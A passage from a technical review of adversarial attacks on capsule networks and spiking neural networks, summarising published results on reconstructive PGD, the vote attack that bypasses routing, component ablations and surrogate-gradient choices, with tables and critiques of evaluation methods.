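2. Move it by α(1 − β) in the direction that lowers the reconstruction error of the newly predicted class.

After each move, the attack clips δ to the budget. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.75, the first move changes each pixel value by 0.0075 and the second by 0.0025. The researchers tuned β separately for each network and dataset to get the most attacks past the detector.

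| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Fooled by PGD | Fooled and undetected | Fooled by reconstructive PGD | Fooled and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Capsule | 99% | 0% | 88.1% | 37.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Grouped convolutional | 100% | 0% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Capsule | 87% | 51% | 84.9% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Grouped convolutional | 100% | 24% | 91.5% | 86.0% |
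| SVHN, 0.1 | Capsule | 99% | 68% | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| SVHN, 0.1 | Grouped convolutional | 100% | 89% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The capsule network had the lower undetected rate under the reconstructive attack on all three datasets. Its detector caught 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier on MNIST, but only 11% on Fashion-MNIST and about 1% on SVHN. Under ordinary PGD on Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network let through twice as many attacks as the grouped convolutional network.

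### Images that change class for people too

Some of the undetected images no longer looked like their original class. When Frosst and colleagues attacked SVHN images with 0 as the target, several of the results looked like zeros to a person. Classifying such an image as a zero is correct, so the attack hasn't really succeeded. However, the published images came from 100 steps of 0.01 each, which is enough to move a pixel across its whole range. Qin and colleagues saw the same effect with perturbations of up to 25/255, often with the capsule network and rarely with the convolutional ones. They concluded that capsule networks use features closer to those people use.

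The attack itself explains part of the resemblance. Its second step pulls the image towards the decoder's reconstruction of the target class, which can make the image look like that class. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack on the grouped convolutional network seldom had that effect.

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), the researchers tried to produce the effect deliberately, and called such attacks deflected. They had found that the single threshold wasn't enough, so they added two more tests. One flags the input if any losing capsule reconstructs it better than the winning capsule does. The other feeds the winning capsule's reconstruction back into the network and flags the input if the reconstruction gets a different class. They also trained the network to give clean images and their reconstructions the same class.

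On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-alarm rate, 28.9% of attacks designed for this defence succeeded undetected, compared with 97.8% and 98.4% for two earlier detectors that didn't use capsules. Much of that difference comes from the classifier, since only 46.8% of the attacks reached their target class. Of those, about 62% also evaded the detectors. The classifier's resistance is doubtful, because CW reached the target class on only 78% of CIFAR-10 images despite having no fixed budget, which is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. PGD didn't show the same sign, since it reached 100% success once the budget exceeded 50/255.

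To test deflection directly, Qin and colleagues asked online workers to label 1,500 SVHN images, with five people per image. The attack budget was 16/255. People gave the target label to 69.7% of the black-box attacks that had fooled the capsule network and passed its detectors, compared with 14.3% of successful black-box attacks on a convolutional network. The capsule images, unlike the convolutional ones, had to pass three tests of whether they looked like the target class. Black-box attacks on the capsule network also succeeded only 29% to 37% of the time, probably on the images that were easiest to turn into the target. White-box attacks produced fewer deflected images, and on CIFAR-10 the attacked images didn't reliably resemble the target class.

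### What PGD does to the votes

All these attacks computed their gradients through the routing procedure. Gu and colleagues examined what happens inside that procedure in their 2021 paper on the vote attack. Their capsule network uses the convolutional layers of ResNet-18 to produce 1,024 primary capsules, which cast 10,240 votes among the ten classes. It classified 92.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

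They measured the angle between each vote and the class capsule it contributes to. The routing equations show why the angle matters. Before squashing, the length of class capsule j is

‖sⱼ‖ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ‖ûᵢⱼ‖ cos(ûᵢⱼ, vⱼ)

so each vote contributes its routing weight times its length times the cosine of the angle. A vote with a weight of 0.1 and a length of 2 adds 0.18 if the cosine is 0.9, but only 0.02 if it is 0.1. A negative cosine makes the capsule shorter.

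On clean images, most votes for the correct class had positive cosines. After PGD, most of these cosines were close to zero, so the votes hardly counted. The votes supporting the strongest wrong class became longer, and routing also gave them larger weights, which shows that routing can strengthen an attack.

PGD reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 17.3% and ResNet-18's to 0%. Gu and colleagues suspected that routing obscures the gradient. They considered BPDA hard to apply because it would need a smooth substitute for several rounds of routing.

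### Leaving routing out of the attack

Their vote attack avoids the problem by ignoring routing while it computes the perturbation. Every vote already belongs to a particular class, so the attacker can average the N votes for each class with equal weights and treat the result as the network's output:

ūⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ûᵢⱼ

zⱼ = log ‖g(ūⱼ)‖

Here g is the squashing function and N is 1,024. The attacker takes normal FGSM or PGD steps on the cross-entropy loss of the logits z, then feeds the finished image to the complete network, including routing. If the votes have changed enough, routing leads to the wrong class.

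Routing also starts with equal weights, since every coefficient is 0.1 in the first round. The vote attack therefore treats the network as if routing stopped after one round, except that the average is about 100 times shorter than the first-round sum. This difference may matter because squashing is nearly flat for long vectors. Lengthening a sum from 10 to 11 raises the output from 0.990 to 0.992, while lengthening an average from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the output by about a fifth. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from avoiding this flat region, and the experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of skipping routing.

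The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over five runs. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.047 for SVHN, and the ℓ2 budget is 1.0.

| Data | What the attack targets | FGSM | 10-step iterative FGSM | PGD | DeepFool (ℓ2) | CW (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 logits | 16.6% | 0.15% | 0% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsule outputs | 44.55% | 24.43% | 17.3% | 26.55% | 18.91% |
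| CIFAR-10 | Capsule votes | 26.21% | 8.12% | 4.83% | 20.83% | 6.66% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 logits | 14.57% | 2.9% | 0.06% | 3.05% | 2.16% |
| SVHN | Capsule outputs | 58.32% | 50.25% | 34.82% | 45.76% | 44.29% |
| SVHN | Capsule votes | 49.16% | 31.46% | 8.11% | 39.31% | 27.94% |

Attacking the votes was more effective in every column. Under PGD it removed about 72% of the capsule network's apparent advantage on CIFAR-10 and 77% on SVHN. It also took 12% less time per image with PGD and half the time with DeepFool. The PGD saving was small because the network still has to compute all the votes.

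The attack's success depends heavily on how the attacker combines the votes. Squashing each vote before averaging worked about as well as the main version and left 4.06% accuracy. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses was far less effective than attacking the outputs, and left 43.31% accuracy. With separate losses, a few votes dominate the gradient and the rest have little influence on the attack.

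### Signs that 4.83% is still too high

In the same paper, 97.5% of PGD examples made on ResNet-18 also fooled the capsule network. If that rate refers to all test images, the capsule network's accuracy was about 2.5%, lower than under the white-box vote attack. Gu and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to the ResNet-18 layers that the two networks share, but a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one is another sign of obfuscated gradients. When examples made by attacking a capsule network's votes were transferred to the target capsule network, they fooled it only 55% of the time.

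Shifting and rotating the images slightly also weakened the capsule network's resistance to attack. After random shifts of up to two pixels and rotations of up to 15 degrees, its accuracy on clean images was still 86.1%. But its accuracy under PGD on the outputs fell from 17.3% to 5.8%, and its accuracy under the vote attack fell to 1.15%.

The vote attack omits routing from both the forward and backward passes, whereas BPDA keeps the forward pass exact. As a result, the vote attack doesn't account for cases where routing counteracts a perturbation. An attack that kept routing in the forward pass and used averaged votes only for the gradient might do better.

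### Adversarially trained capsule networks

Gu and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on PGD examples made with eight steps, and tested them with 40 steps.

| Data | Network and training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD on logits or capsule outputs | PGD on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, logits | 79.45% | 43.91% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsule, outputs | 75.0% | 45.49% | 43.65% |
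| CIFAR-10 | Capsule, outputs and votes | 76.42% | 49.62% | 44.12% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18, logits | 87.9% | 36.05% | – |
| SVHN | Capsule, outputs | 86.0% | 33.40% | 30.44% |
| SVHN | Capsule, outputs and votes | 83.89% | 39.13% | 34.92% |

On CIFAR-10, the capsule network seems to lead ResNet-18 by 1.6 points when the attack targets its outputs. Under the vote attack, the capsule network's 43.65% and ResNet-18's 43.91% differ by less than the variation between runs. The capsule network also has lower clean accuracy, and on SVHN it is 5.6 points behind under the vote attack.

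On CIFAR-10, adversarial training narrowed the gap between the two attacks from 12.5 points to 1.8, which suggests that gradients through routing become more informative after such training. Including votes in training raised accuracy by 4.1 points under the output attack but only 0.5 under the vote attack, so someone who tested only with the output attack would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Training on vote attacks alone didn't work, because the network can adapt its routing to counter them.

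### The detector under vote attack

The vote attack also works against the single-threshold detector. The attacker uses the vote loss for the first move of the reconstructive attack and leaves the second move unchanged. In Gu and colleagues' test on Fashion-MNIST, this raised the share of successful, undetected PGD attacks on the capsule network from 78.2% to 86.1%. The share for the grouped convolutional network was 81.2%, so the capsule network no longer had the advantage that Qin and colleagues reported. The capsule network's share also rose from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN.

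Gu and colleagues didn't try the vote attack on the later system with three detectors. They confirmed that some undetected SVHN images look like a different class to people, even at a budget of 0.047, though images with large digits or thin strokes are hard to change in this way. In their 2022 survey *Learning with Capsules*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues still describe capsule features as more aligned with human perception and cite this effect as a possible answer to adversarial examples.

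### Why the vote attack doesn't settle the ranking

Without adversarial training, the capsule network kept 4.83% accuracy under the vote attack and ResNet-18 kept none. Gu and colleagues still decline to call capsule networks more robust, for two reasons. The first is that the vote matrices give the capsule network more parameters than ResNet-18. Those matrices hold about 1.3 million numbers, compared with roughly 11 million in ResNet-18, so size alone seems unlikely to explain much. The second, more convincing reason is that stronger attacks may exist, and the transfer result suggests that they do. Gu and colleagues propose stronger attacks and certification as the next steps.

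They also note that the vote attack would need changes for other capsule designs. In EM routing, for example, an attacker could target the separate number that represents an object's presence.

### Attacks and defences for other capsule designs

The stacked capsule autoencoder has no routing to bypass. It learns mostly without labels, by finding parts in an image and combining them into objects. Each object capsule outputs the probability that its object is present, and a clustering step turns these probabilities into a class. Dai and Xiong (2020), in *An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder*, select the capsules whose output is above average for the image and search for a small perturbation p that makes them inactive:

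minimise ‖p‖₂ + α · Σ (outputs of the selected capsules)

The attack needs no gradient from the clustering step. It fooled the network on all 5,000 test images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a ten-class set of traffic signs, with average ℓ2 distortions between 0.83 and 1.42. The network had classified all these images correctly before the attack, but its clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and the traffic signs was only 56% to 64%.

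Dai and Xiong (2022), in *Towards Robust Stacked Capsule Autoencoder with Hybrid Adversarial Training*, defended the network by training it to reconstruct the clean image from an attacked one. In the first half of training, the network also had to match the outputs of a normally trained teacher on the clean image. Under attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 4, MNIST accuracy rose from 0.76% to 82.14% with the better of two clustering methods, while clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Fashion-MNIST accuracy under attack reached only about 37%. The defence was tested against a single type of attack, so accuracy may be lower under others.

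Dai and Xiong also list defences for networks with dynamic routing, including one by Garg and colleagues that combines adversarial training with thermometer encoding. Athalye and colleagues had already found that combination weaker than adversarial training alone.

Papers on newer capsule designs still base their robustness claims on general-purpose attacks. *OrthCaps* (2024), which removes redundant capsules and replaces dynamic routing with a form of attention, reports 9% higher accuracy than an ordinary capsule network under 40-step PGD on CIFAR-10. It also wrongly counts longer attack times and more queries as evidence of robustness. *MSPCaps* (2025) used FGSM and a ten-step iterative attack. Its large version stayed accurate as the budget grew, but its small version fell below the original capsule network at budgets above 0.01. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the same ten-step attack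 hadn't converged. Aimed at the outputs, it left the capsule network with 24.43% accuracy, about five times the accuracy that remained after PGD on the votes.

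## Which parts of a capsule network affect its robustness, 2021 to 2025

The vote attack bypassed one component, routing, and showed that the network was less robust than it had appeared. Two other studies removed or replaced components to find out what each contributes to robustness. One tested networks on transformed images and overlapping digits but ran no attacks, while the other tested them on transformed and attacked images.

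### Transformed images and attacked images

Discussions of capsule networks often mix resistance to attack with tolerance of affine transformations, which rotate, shift, scale or shear an image. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, list resistance to affine transformations and to single-pixel attacks together. The usual test of this tolerance is AffNIST, a set of transformed digits on which Sabour and colleagues reported 79% accuracy for their capsule network. Each image shows a digit on a 40×40 canvas, randomly rotated by up to 20 degrees, sheared by up to 45 degrees, rescaled by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2 and shifted by up to eight pixels.

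An attacker could instead search for the worst rotation or shift. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that leading image classifiers are vulnerable to this too, and that gradient methods can't find the worst case as reliably as they can for small pixel changes. AffNIST measures average performance on random transformations, so it doesn't cover either kind of attack.

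Gaining one kind of robustness can even reduce the other. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simple two-class task in which one pixel is a strong clue to the class and many others are weak clues. A model that relies on the strong pixel can resist small changes to every pixel. But shifting the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong pixel to any of 49 positions and hide it among the others. A model that ignores those positions withstands the shift, but it depends on the weak clues, which small changes can cancel.

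*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler example, in which one class is a white dot and the other a black dot, both on a grey background. A linear classifier that must give every shifted copy of an image the same label can use only the average brightness. With grey as 0 and the white dot as 1, an attacker can bring the average to zero by darkening each of the image's d pixels by 1/d. This is an ℓ2 distance of 1/√d, or 0.036 for a 28×28 image. If the classifier can use the dot's position, the attacker may have to erase the dot, which is a distance of 1. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Singla and colleagues found that fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones, and that making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more robust.

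### Five components on transformed digits

In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu and colleagues identified five features that distinguish the 2017 capsule network from a common convolutional network: the vote matrices, dynamic routing, squashing, the margin loss and the reconstruction network. To compare networks fairly on AffNIST, they stopped training each one when it reached about 99.22% accuracy on ordinary digits.

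| Network | Parameters | AffNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with fully connected layers | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Original capsule network | 13.5 million | 79% |
| Capsule, no routing | 13.5 million | 81.81% |
| Capsule, shared matrices | 7.5 million | 89.03% |
| Capsule, shared matrices, no routing | 7.5 million | 93.21% |
| Convolutional, with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.11% |

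The simplest network did best. It has the capsule network's two convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions, and one output layer. Sabour and colleagues' baseline had no such pooling. It also had 5×5 kernels, while their capsule network had 9×9 ones. When Gu and colleagues gave the capsule network 5×5 kernels, it scored 70.34%, which reduces its lead over the baseline from 13 points to about 4. (Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell by about a point as well.)

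Sharing the vote matrices helps for the same reason pooling does. In the original design, every primary capsule has its own matrix, so a stroke that moves to a new position is transformed by a different matrix. With one shared matrix and equal weights for all votes, the capsule layer does almost the same calculation as global average pooling. Gu and Tresp had already proposed this simplified network in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* (2019), after finding that removing routing didn't reduce affine robustness.

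Gu and colleagues then changed one component of the simplified network at a time, without stopping training early. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Change to the simplified network | AffNIST accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.55% ± 1.47 |
| Add dynamic routing | 90.07% ± 0.98 |
| Give each capsule its own matrix | 80.49% ± 0.34 |
| Remove squashing | 80.42% ± 0.39 |
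| Remove reconstruction | 93.49% ± 0.46 |
| Reconstruct from all class capsules | 95.09% ± 0.56 |
| Replace margin loss with cross-entropy | 94.67% ± 0.43 |

Separate matrices reduced affine robustness the most, and routing also reduced it somewhat. Squashing appears to help, but removing it also lowered accuracy on ordinary digits (to 97.93%), so the drop on affine-transformed digits isn't purely a loss of robustness. The loss function and the reconstruction network had effects about as small as the variation between runs.

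Routing and separate matrices do help a capsule network recognize two overlapping digits in an image. Removing routing lowered accuracy from 93.26% to 90.07%, and sharing the matrices lowered it to 86.44%. A convolutional network with large kernels and fully connected layers was still more accurate on this task, at 97.11% compared with 95.18% for the capsule network.

Capsules did better than a convolutional network on new viewpoints in one test. *Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (Hahn, Pyeon and Kim, 2019) trained networks on photographs of toys taken from some camera heights and tested them on photographs taken from other heights. The error rate was 17.7% for a convolutional network with average pooling and 16.4% for one with a capsule layer and dynamic routing. The difference is small, but it comes from ten runs and a baseline that uses pooling.

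Gu and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks in their study, despite its title. They left them out because new attacks and defences kept overturning earlier results, which made it difficult to reach a solid conclusion. The AffNIST ranking is a poor predictor of adversarial robustness. The top network ranked first because of global average pooling, which is a source of the shift invariance that reduced adversarial robustness in Singla and colleagues' experiments.

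### Four networks under PGD

*RobCaps*, a 2023 study by Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, tested both kinds of robustness on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. It compared the 2017 capsule network, the deeper DeepCaps, the residual network ResNet20, and a convolutional network of the same depth as DeepCaps. On transformed images, ResNet20 was more accurate than DeepCaps on MNIST (96.39% versus 87.60%) and on traffic signs, but less accurate on CIFAR-10 (75.84% versus 78.66%).

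Under white-box PGD, the two networks also changed places between datasets:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.05 | 1.20% | 86.78% |
| Traffic signs, 0.02 | 50.35% | 18.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 37.49% | 1.41% |

The researchers concluded that capsules help on more complex images. Michels and colleagues had found the opposite in 2019. Their capsule networks were harder to fool than convolutional ones on MNIST but easier to fool on CIFAR-10, so image complexity can't be the whole explanation. Capsule design seems to matter at least as much, since the shallow capsule network did far better than DeepCaps on MNIST and overtook ResNet20 at a budget of about 0.065.

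DeepCaps was also more robust than the convolutional network of equal depth on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. This is the study's best evidence that capsules improve robustness, but capsules are not the only difference between the two networks. The convolutional one uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, where DeepCaps uses squashing. Singla and colleagues note that earlier work found batch normalisation can itself reduce adversarial robustness.

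The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.005 is very small. If pixels run from 0 to 1, which the paper doesn't specify, it equals 1.3 grey levels, or about a sixth of the usual 8/255. On that scale, DeepCaps misclassified more than 60% of the images after a change barely large enough to store in an image file. It was more robust than ResNet20 in this test, but neither network is robust compared with adversarially trained networks. The researchers also enlarged the images to 64×64 pixels, which gives an attacker four times as many values to change. They don't report the number of PGD steps.

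### Carlini–Wagner with five to ten iterations

Capsule networks did better against the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack on all three datasets. Each cell gives the mean ℓ2 distortion, followed by the fooling rate on 500 images.

| Data | Shallow capsule | DeepCaps | Convolutional, equal depth | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.59 (98.6%) | 1.24 (86.8%) | 0.95 (100%) | 0.94 (100%) |
| Traffic signs | 1.31 (100%) | 1.16 (98.8%) | 0.59 (100%) | 0.34 (100%) |
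| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.34 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) | 0.12 (100%) |

However, the attack ran for at most ten iterations on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. The researchers used the CleverHans software library, which runs this attack for up to 1,000 iterations by default. The manual for its *attacks module* warns that using only a few iterations produces larger distortions. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that CW often needs thousands of iterations, and presents a faster attack that gets comparable results with as few as 100.

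Stopping an attack early inflates the distortion for every network, but probably not equally. An attack needs more iterations when following the gradient works poorly, as can happen after several rounds of routing. Marchisio and colleagues treated needing more iterations as a sign of robustness, but it may only mean that the search was slow.

On MNIST, CW failed on 13.2% of images for DeepCaps, and its limit of ten iterations is a more likely reason than real resistance. CW has no distance limit, so it should eventually fool any network on every image. PGD had also cut the same network's accuracy to 1.20% with a budget of 0.05, so adversarial examples exist close to nearly every image. CW did have a harder task, though, because it had to reach a particular wrong class.

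On CIFAR-10, the attack also had to give the target class a confidence 0.5 higher than the correct one. If the researchers applied this margin to the networks' raw outputs, it was much stricter for DeepCaps than for the convolutional networks, because capsule lengths in DeepCaps can't differ by more than 1.

*RobCaps* also tested adversarial training on DeepCaps. Training on PGD examples with a budget of 0.03 raised the network's accuracy under PGD on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Under CW, its mean distortion rose from 1.16 to 1.44 on traffic signs and from 0.34 to 0.84 on CIFAR-10, where the fooling rate fell from 100% to 96.6%. The researchers didn't adversarially train ResNet20 or the other convolutional network, so these results confirm that adversarial training works on capsules but don't show how the architectures compare. The vote-attack study adversarially trained both kinds of network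 and found that the capsule network was no more robust than the convolutional one once the attack targeted its votes.

### Dynamic routing, no routing and self-routing

To isolate the effect of routing, the researchers trained two more versions of DeepCaps. One stops after a single round, so every vote has equal weight. The other uses Hahn and colleagues' self-routing in its last layer. In self-routing, each capsule i has a second learned matrix Rᵢ that turns its own vector uᵢ into routing weights, without comparing votes:

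cᵢ = softmax(Rᵢ uᵢ)

aⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ aᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of a lower capsule and aⱼ is that of a class. The class activation is a weighted average of separate estimates from many lower capsules. If 100 lower capsules are equally active, corrupting one can change the class activation by at most 0.01. But an attacker who alters the whole image can still corrupt many at once.

Hahn and colleagues put different capsule layers on the same ResNet-20 base and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.1. The attack succeeded least often against self-routing and most often against the purely convolutional versions. Hahn and colleagues concluded that a capsule network may not need agreement between votes to be robust. But resisting a single large FGSM step is weak evidence of robustness. In Yoon's 2017 experiment, a capsule network was the more robust model under FGSM at the largest budget but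 the less robust one under the iterative attack.

The results for the three versions of DeepCaps were as follows, again with CW fooling rates in brackets.

| Routing | Transformed CIFAR-10 | CW, MNIST | CW, traffic signs | CW, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 78.66% | 1.24 (86.8%) | 1.16 (98.8%) | 0.34 (100%) |
| None | 79.86% | 1.62 (74.0%) | 1.27 (84.11%) | 0.46 (100%) |
| Self-routing | 77.37% | 2.28 (48.6%) | 1.02 (54.4%) | 0.52 (99.2%) |

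Removing dynamic routing slightly improved accuracy on transformed images, in line with Gu and colleagues' results. On traffic signs, accuracy was 84.54% without routing, but the paper gives the accuracy with dynamic routing as 81.14% in one table and 84.14% in another, so the size of the effect is unclear. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that routing amplifies false agreements between votes along with true ones, which makes the network more confident in wrong answers.

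Removing routing also made the network harder to fool with CW on all three datasets. Self-routing had the lowest fooling rates, but the attack's shortness may have helped it the most. Its class activations are averages of softmax outputs, and a softmax output close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes in its inputs, with a slope about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. CW normally avoids this by using logits, but self-routing has no ordinary logits at its output.

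The results differed under PGD. On MNIST, the network with dynamic routing was slightly more robust than the one without it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell faster without routing as the attack budget grew, so routing appeared to help. The paper nevertheless concludes that dynamic routing doesn't contribute much to robustness, and cites the CIFAR-10 curves as support.

Both the curves and the conclusion could be right if routing weakens PGD without making the network harder to fool. In the vote-attack study, bypassing routing cut a capsule network's accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 4.83%. The same effect could make accuracy fall more slowly in the version of DeepCaps with routing. *RobCaps* doesn't include a vote attack, which could have tested this. Another check would have been to exchange adversarial examples between the versions of DeepCaps, but *RobCaps* exchanges them only between DeepCaps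 and ResNet20. There is good evidence that dynamic routing doesn't help with transformed images, but its effect on resistance to attack remains unsettled.

### Tests of newer capsule designs

Later papers replace dynamic routing with methods that need less computation, usually for efficiency or better accuracy, and add a short robustness test. In the PGD test in *OrthCaps*, with a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the new network kept 23.52% accuracy, compared with 14.62% for the original capsule network and 0.35% for a seven-layer convolutional network. Part of the new network's lead over the original comes from its higher clean accuracy, about 87% compared with 69%. Under attack, the new network kept about 27% of its clean accuracy and the original about 21%.

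Both capsule results are also surprisingly high for undefended networks. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the budget is three times the usual one, and most images should have adversarial examples within it. The gradients for the 40 PGD steps had to pass through each network's routing, and no attack targeted the votes.

*MSPCaps* (2025) extracts features at three scales and compares votes from neighbouring scales only once. Its large version has 10.9 million parameters and 92.88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while its small version has 344,300 parameters and 88.71%. The researchers tested both versions against FGSM and ten steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start, but compared them only with the original capsule network, which had 74.88% clean accuracy in their experiments. The design starts with a residual convolutional network, so testing that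 network without capsules would have been more informative.

The researchers took the large version's steady accuracy at growing attack budgets as strong robustness, but it is also one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The loss function could be responsible, though the paper doesn't specify which loss the attack used. If it used the margin loss, on which the network trains, the attack had no gradient to follow on confidently classified images, and a larger, more confident network would have more of those images than a small one.

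High accuracy under FGSM and ten-step BIM isn't enough to support a claim of robustness, because the attacks may just be too weak. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that measured robustness is particularly sensitive to an attack's settings, and that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under AutoAttack. In current work on conventional networks, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* uses ten-step PGD only to choose which saved version of a network to keep, then evaluates it with AutoAttack and a second set of strong attacks. *Auto-ART* uses 100 PGD steps by default.

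A vote attack on *MSPCaps* would need little adaptation. In the standard configuration, each class capsule is a weighted sum of four votes, all from the coarsest scale, and the finer scales only help to set the weights. An attacker could average each class's four votes with equal weights, compute a cross-entropy loss from the lengths of the averages, and follow its gradient without going through the routing step.

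## Gradient attacks adapted to spiking networks, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, Sharmin and colleagues were running PGD directly on spiking networks, using a surrogate for the spike function's missing derivative. The strength of the attack depended on which surrogate the attacker chose. Later researchers looked for better surrogates, and the measured robustness of spiking networks fell.

### Why the surrogate matters

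Suppose a neuron's membrane potential is 0.6 below its threshold. The true derivative of its spike is zero. A rectangular surrogate with a half-width of 0.5 also gives zero, because it passes gradient only for potentials within 0.5 of the threshold. The arctangent surrogate, 1/(1 + (πx)²), where x is the distance from the threshold, gives about 0.22. Of these two surrogates, only the arctangent lets an attacker take this neuron into account.

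PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the size of the surrogate matters only when it changes a sign, which happens easily. Suppose a pixel affects the loss through two neurons, one 0.1 from its threshold with an effect of +1 and one 0.6 away with an effect of −5. With a rectangular surrogate of height 1, the gradient is 1 + 0 = +1, so the attacker brightens the pixel. With the arctangent surrogate, the gradient is 0.91 − 1.10 = −0.19, so the attacker darkens it.

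A surrogate gradient should count a neuron only if the perturbation can push it across its threshold. A surrogate that is too narrow leaves out neurons the attack could have flipped, and one that is too wide includes neurons the attack can't flip. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, call these failures gradient vanishing and gradient mismatch. In both cases, the network looks robust because the attack perturbs the input in the wrong direction.

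Binary inputs add another difficulty because an attacker can't adjust a value slightly to follow the gradient, only change it from 0 to 1 or back. Liang and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with spike-compatible gradients, which use random sampling to convert the gradient into binary changes. When Lun and colleagues tried the method on 100 recordings from CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, it fooled the network on all of them, but it was inefficient, typically changing about 2,200 entries in each.

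### Seven surrogates on the same network

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, measured how much the choice of surrogate gradient matters. They ran Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, on fixed networks and changed only the surrogate in the backward pass. Each test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. The table gives the share of these images that the network misclassified after the attack at ε = 0.031.

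| Surrogate used by the attacker | Spike-trained VGG-16 | Converted VGG-16 | SEW-ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 55.4% |
| Complementary error function | 90.6% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 54.4% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 54.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 41.7% | 64.3% | 55.5% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 90.2% | 85.1% | 56.0% |
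| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 21.8% | 85.9% | 40.4% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 83.5% | 83.0% | 34.1% |

On the spike-trained VGG-16, robust accuracy on these images is 82.6% with the fast sigmoid and 5.4% with the arctangent. The network and the budget are the same in both cases. (The paper's running text gives 64.6% for the arctangent attack, which must be a slip, since the same attack already fooled 67.1% of the images at less than half the budget.)

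An evaluator who used only the fast sigmoid could still have noticed a problem. On CIFAR-100, the attack's success rate rose only from 17.8% to 19.7% when ε increased fivefold, from 0.0062 to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues list such a small gain from a larger ε as one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

No surrogate works best on every network. The fast sigmoid, as Xu and colleagues define it, is very wide. At a distance of 2 from the threshold, it still has a fifth of its peak value, while the arctangent has about a fortieth. This width could explain why it failed on the spike-trained VGG-16, but it did well on the converted one. The piecewise exponential was among the worst on both VGG networks and the best on ImageNet. The choice of surrogate matters less when a larger perturbation makes the attack easier. On an ImageNet network, success rates ranged from 44% to 81% at ε = 0.0062,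 but all seven surrogates exceeded 94% at ε = 0.031.

Reusing the training surrogate in the attack isn't reliable either. When Xu and colleagues attacked networks trained with HIRE-SNN, that method's own surrogate was the strongest of eight on CIFAR-10, with a 98.5% success rate. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 68.0%, while the piecewise linear surrogate reached 95.9%.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW-ResNets, a spiking version of residual networks, are about as robust as several defended networks. It attributes this to their sparse input gradients, which it traces partly to the arctangent surrogate, and it checks the size of the gradients to rule out masking. But the attacker uses a surrogate only to compute gradients, and the finished network classifies images without one. If the sparsity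 comes from the surrogate, an attacker may be able to remove it by choosing another. The size of a gradient also doesn't show whether it points in a direction that helps the attack. Xu and colleagues fooled an undefended SEW-ResNet-18 on 93% of images.

### Attacking the firing rate

Another approach avoids using the derivative of single spikes. In *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Bu, Ding and colleagues first tested whether spike timing matters to these networks by shuffling each neuron's output spikes in time, which keeps the number of spikes but destroys their order. The accuracy of a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Even on CIFAR10-DVS, where the input changes over time, accuracy fell only from 77.0% to 75.4%.

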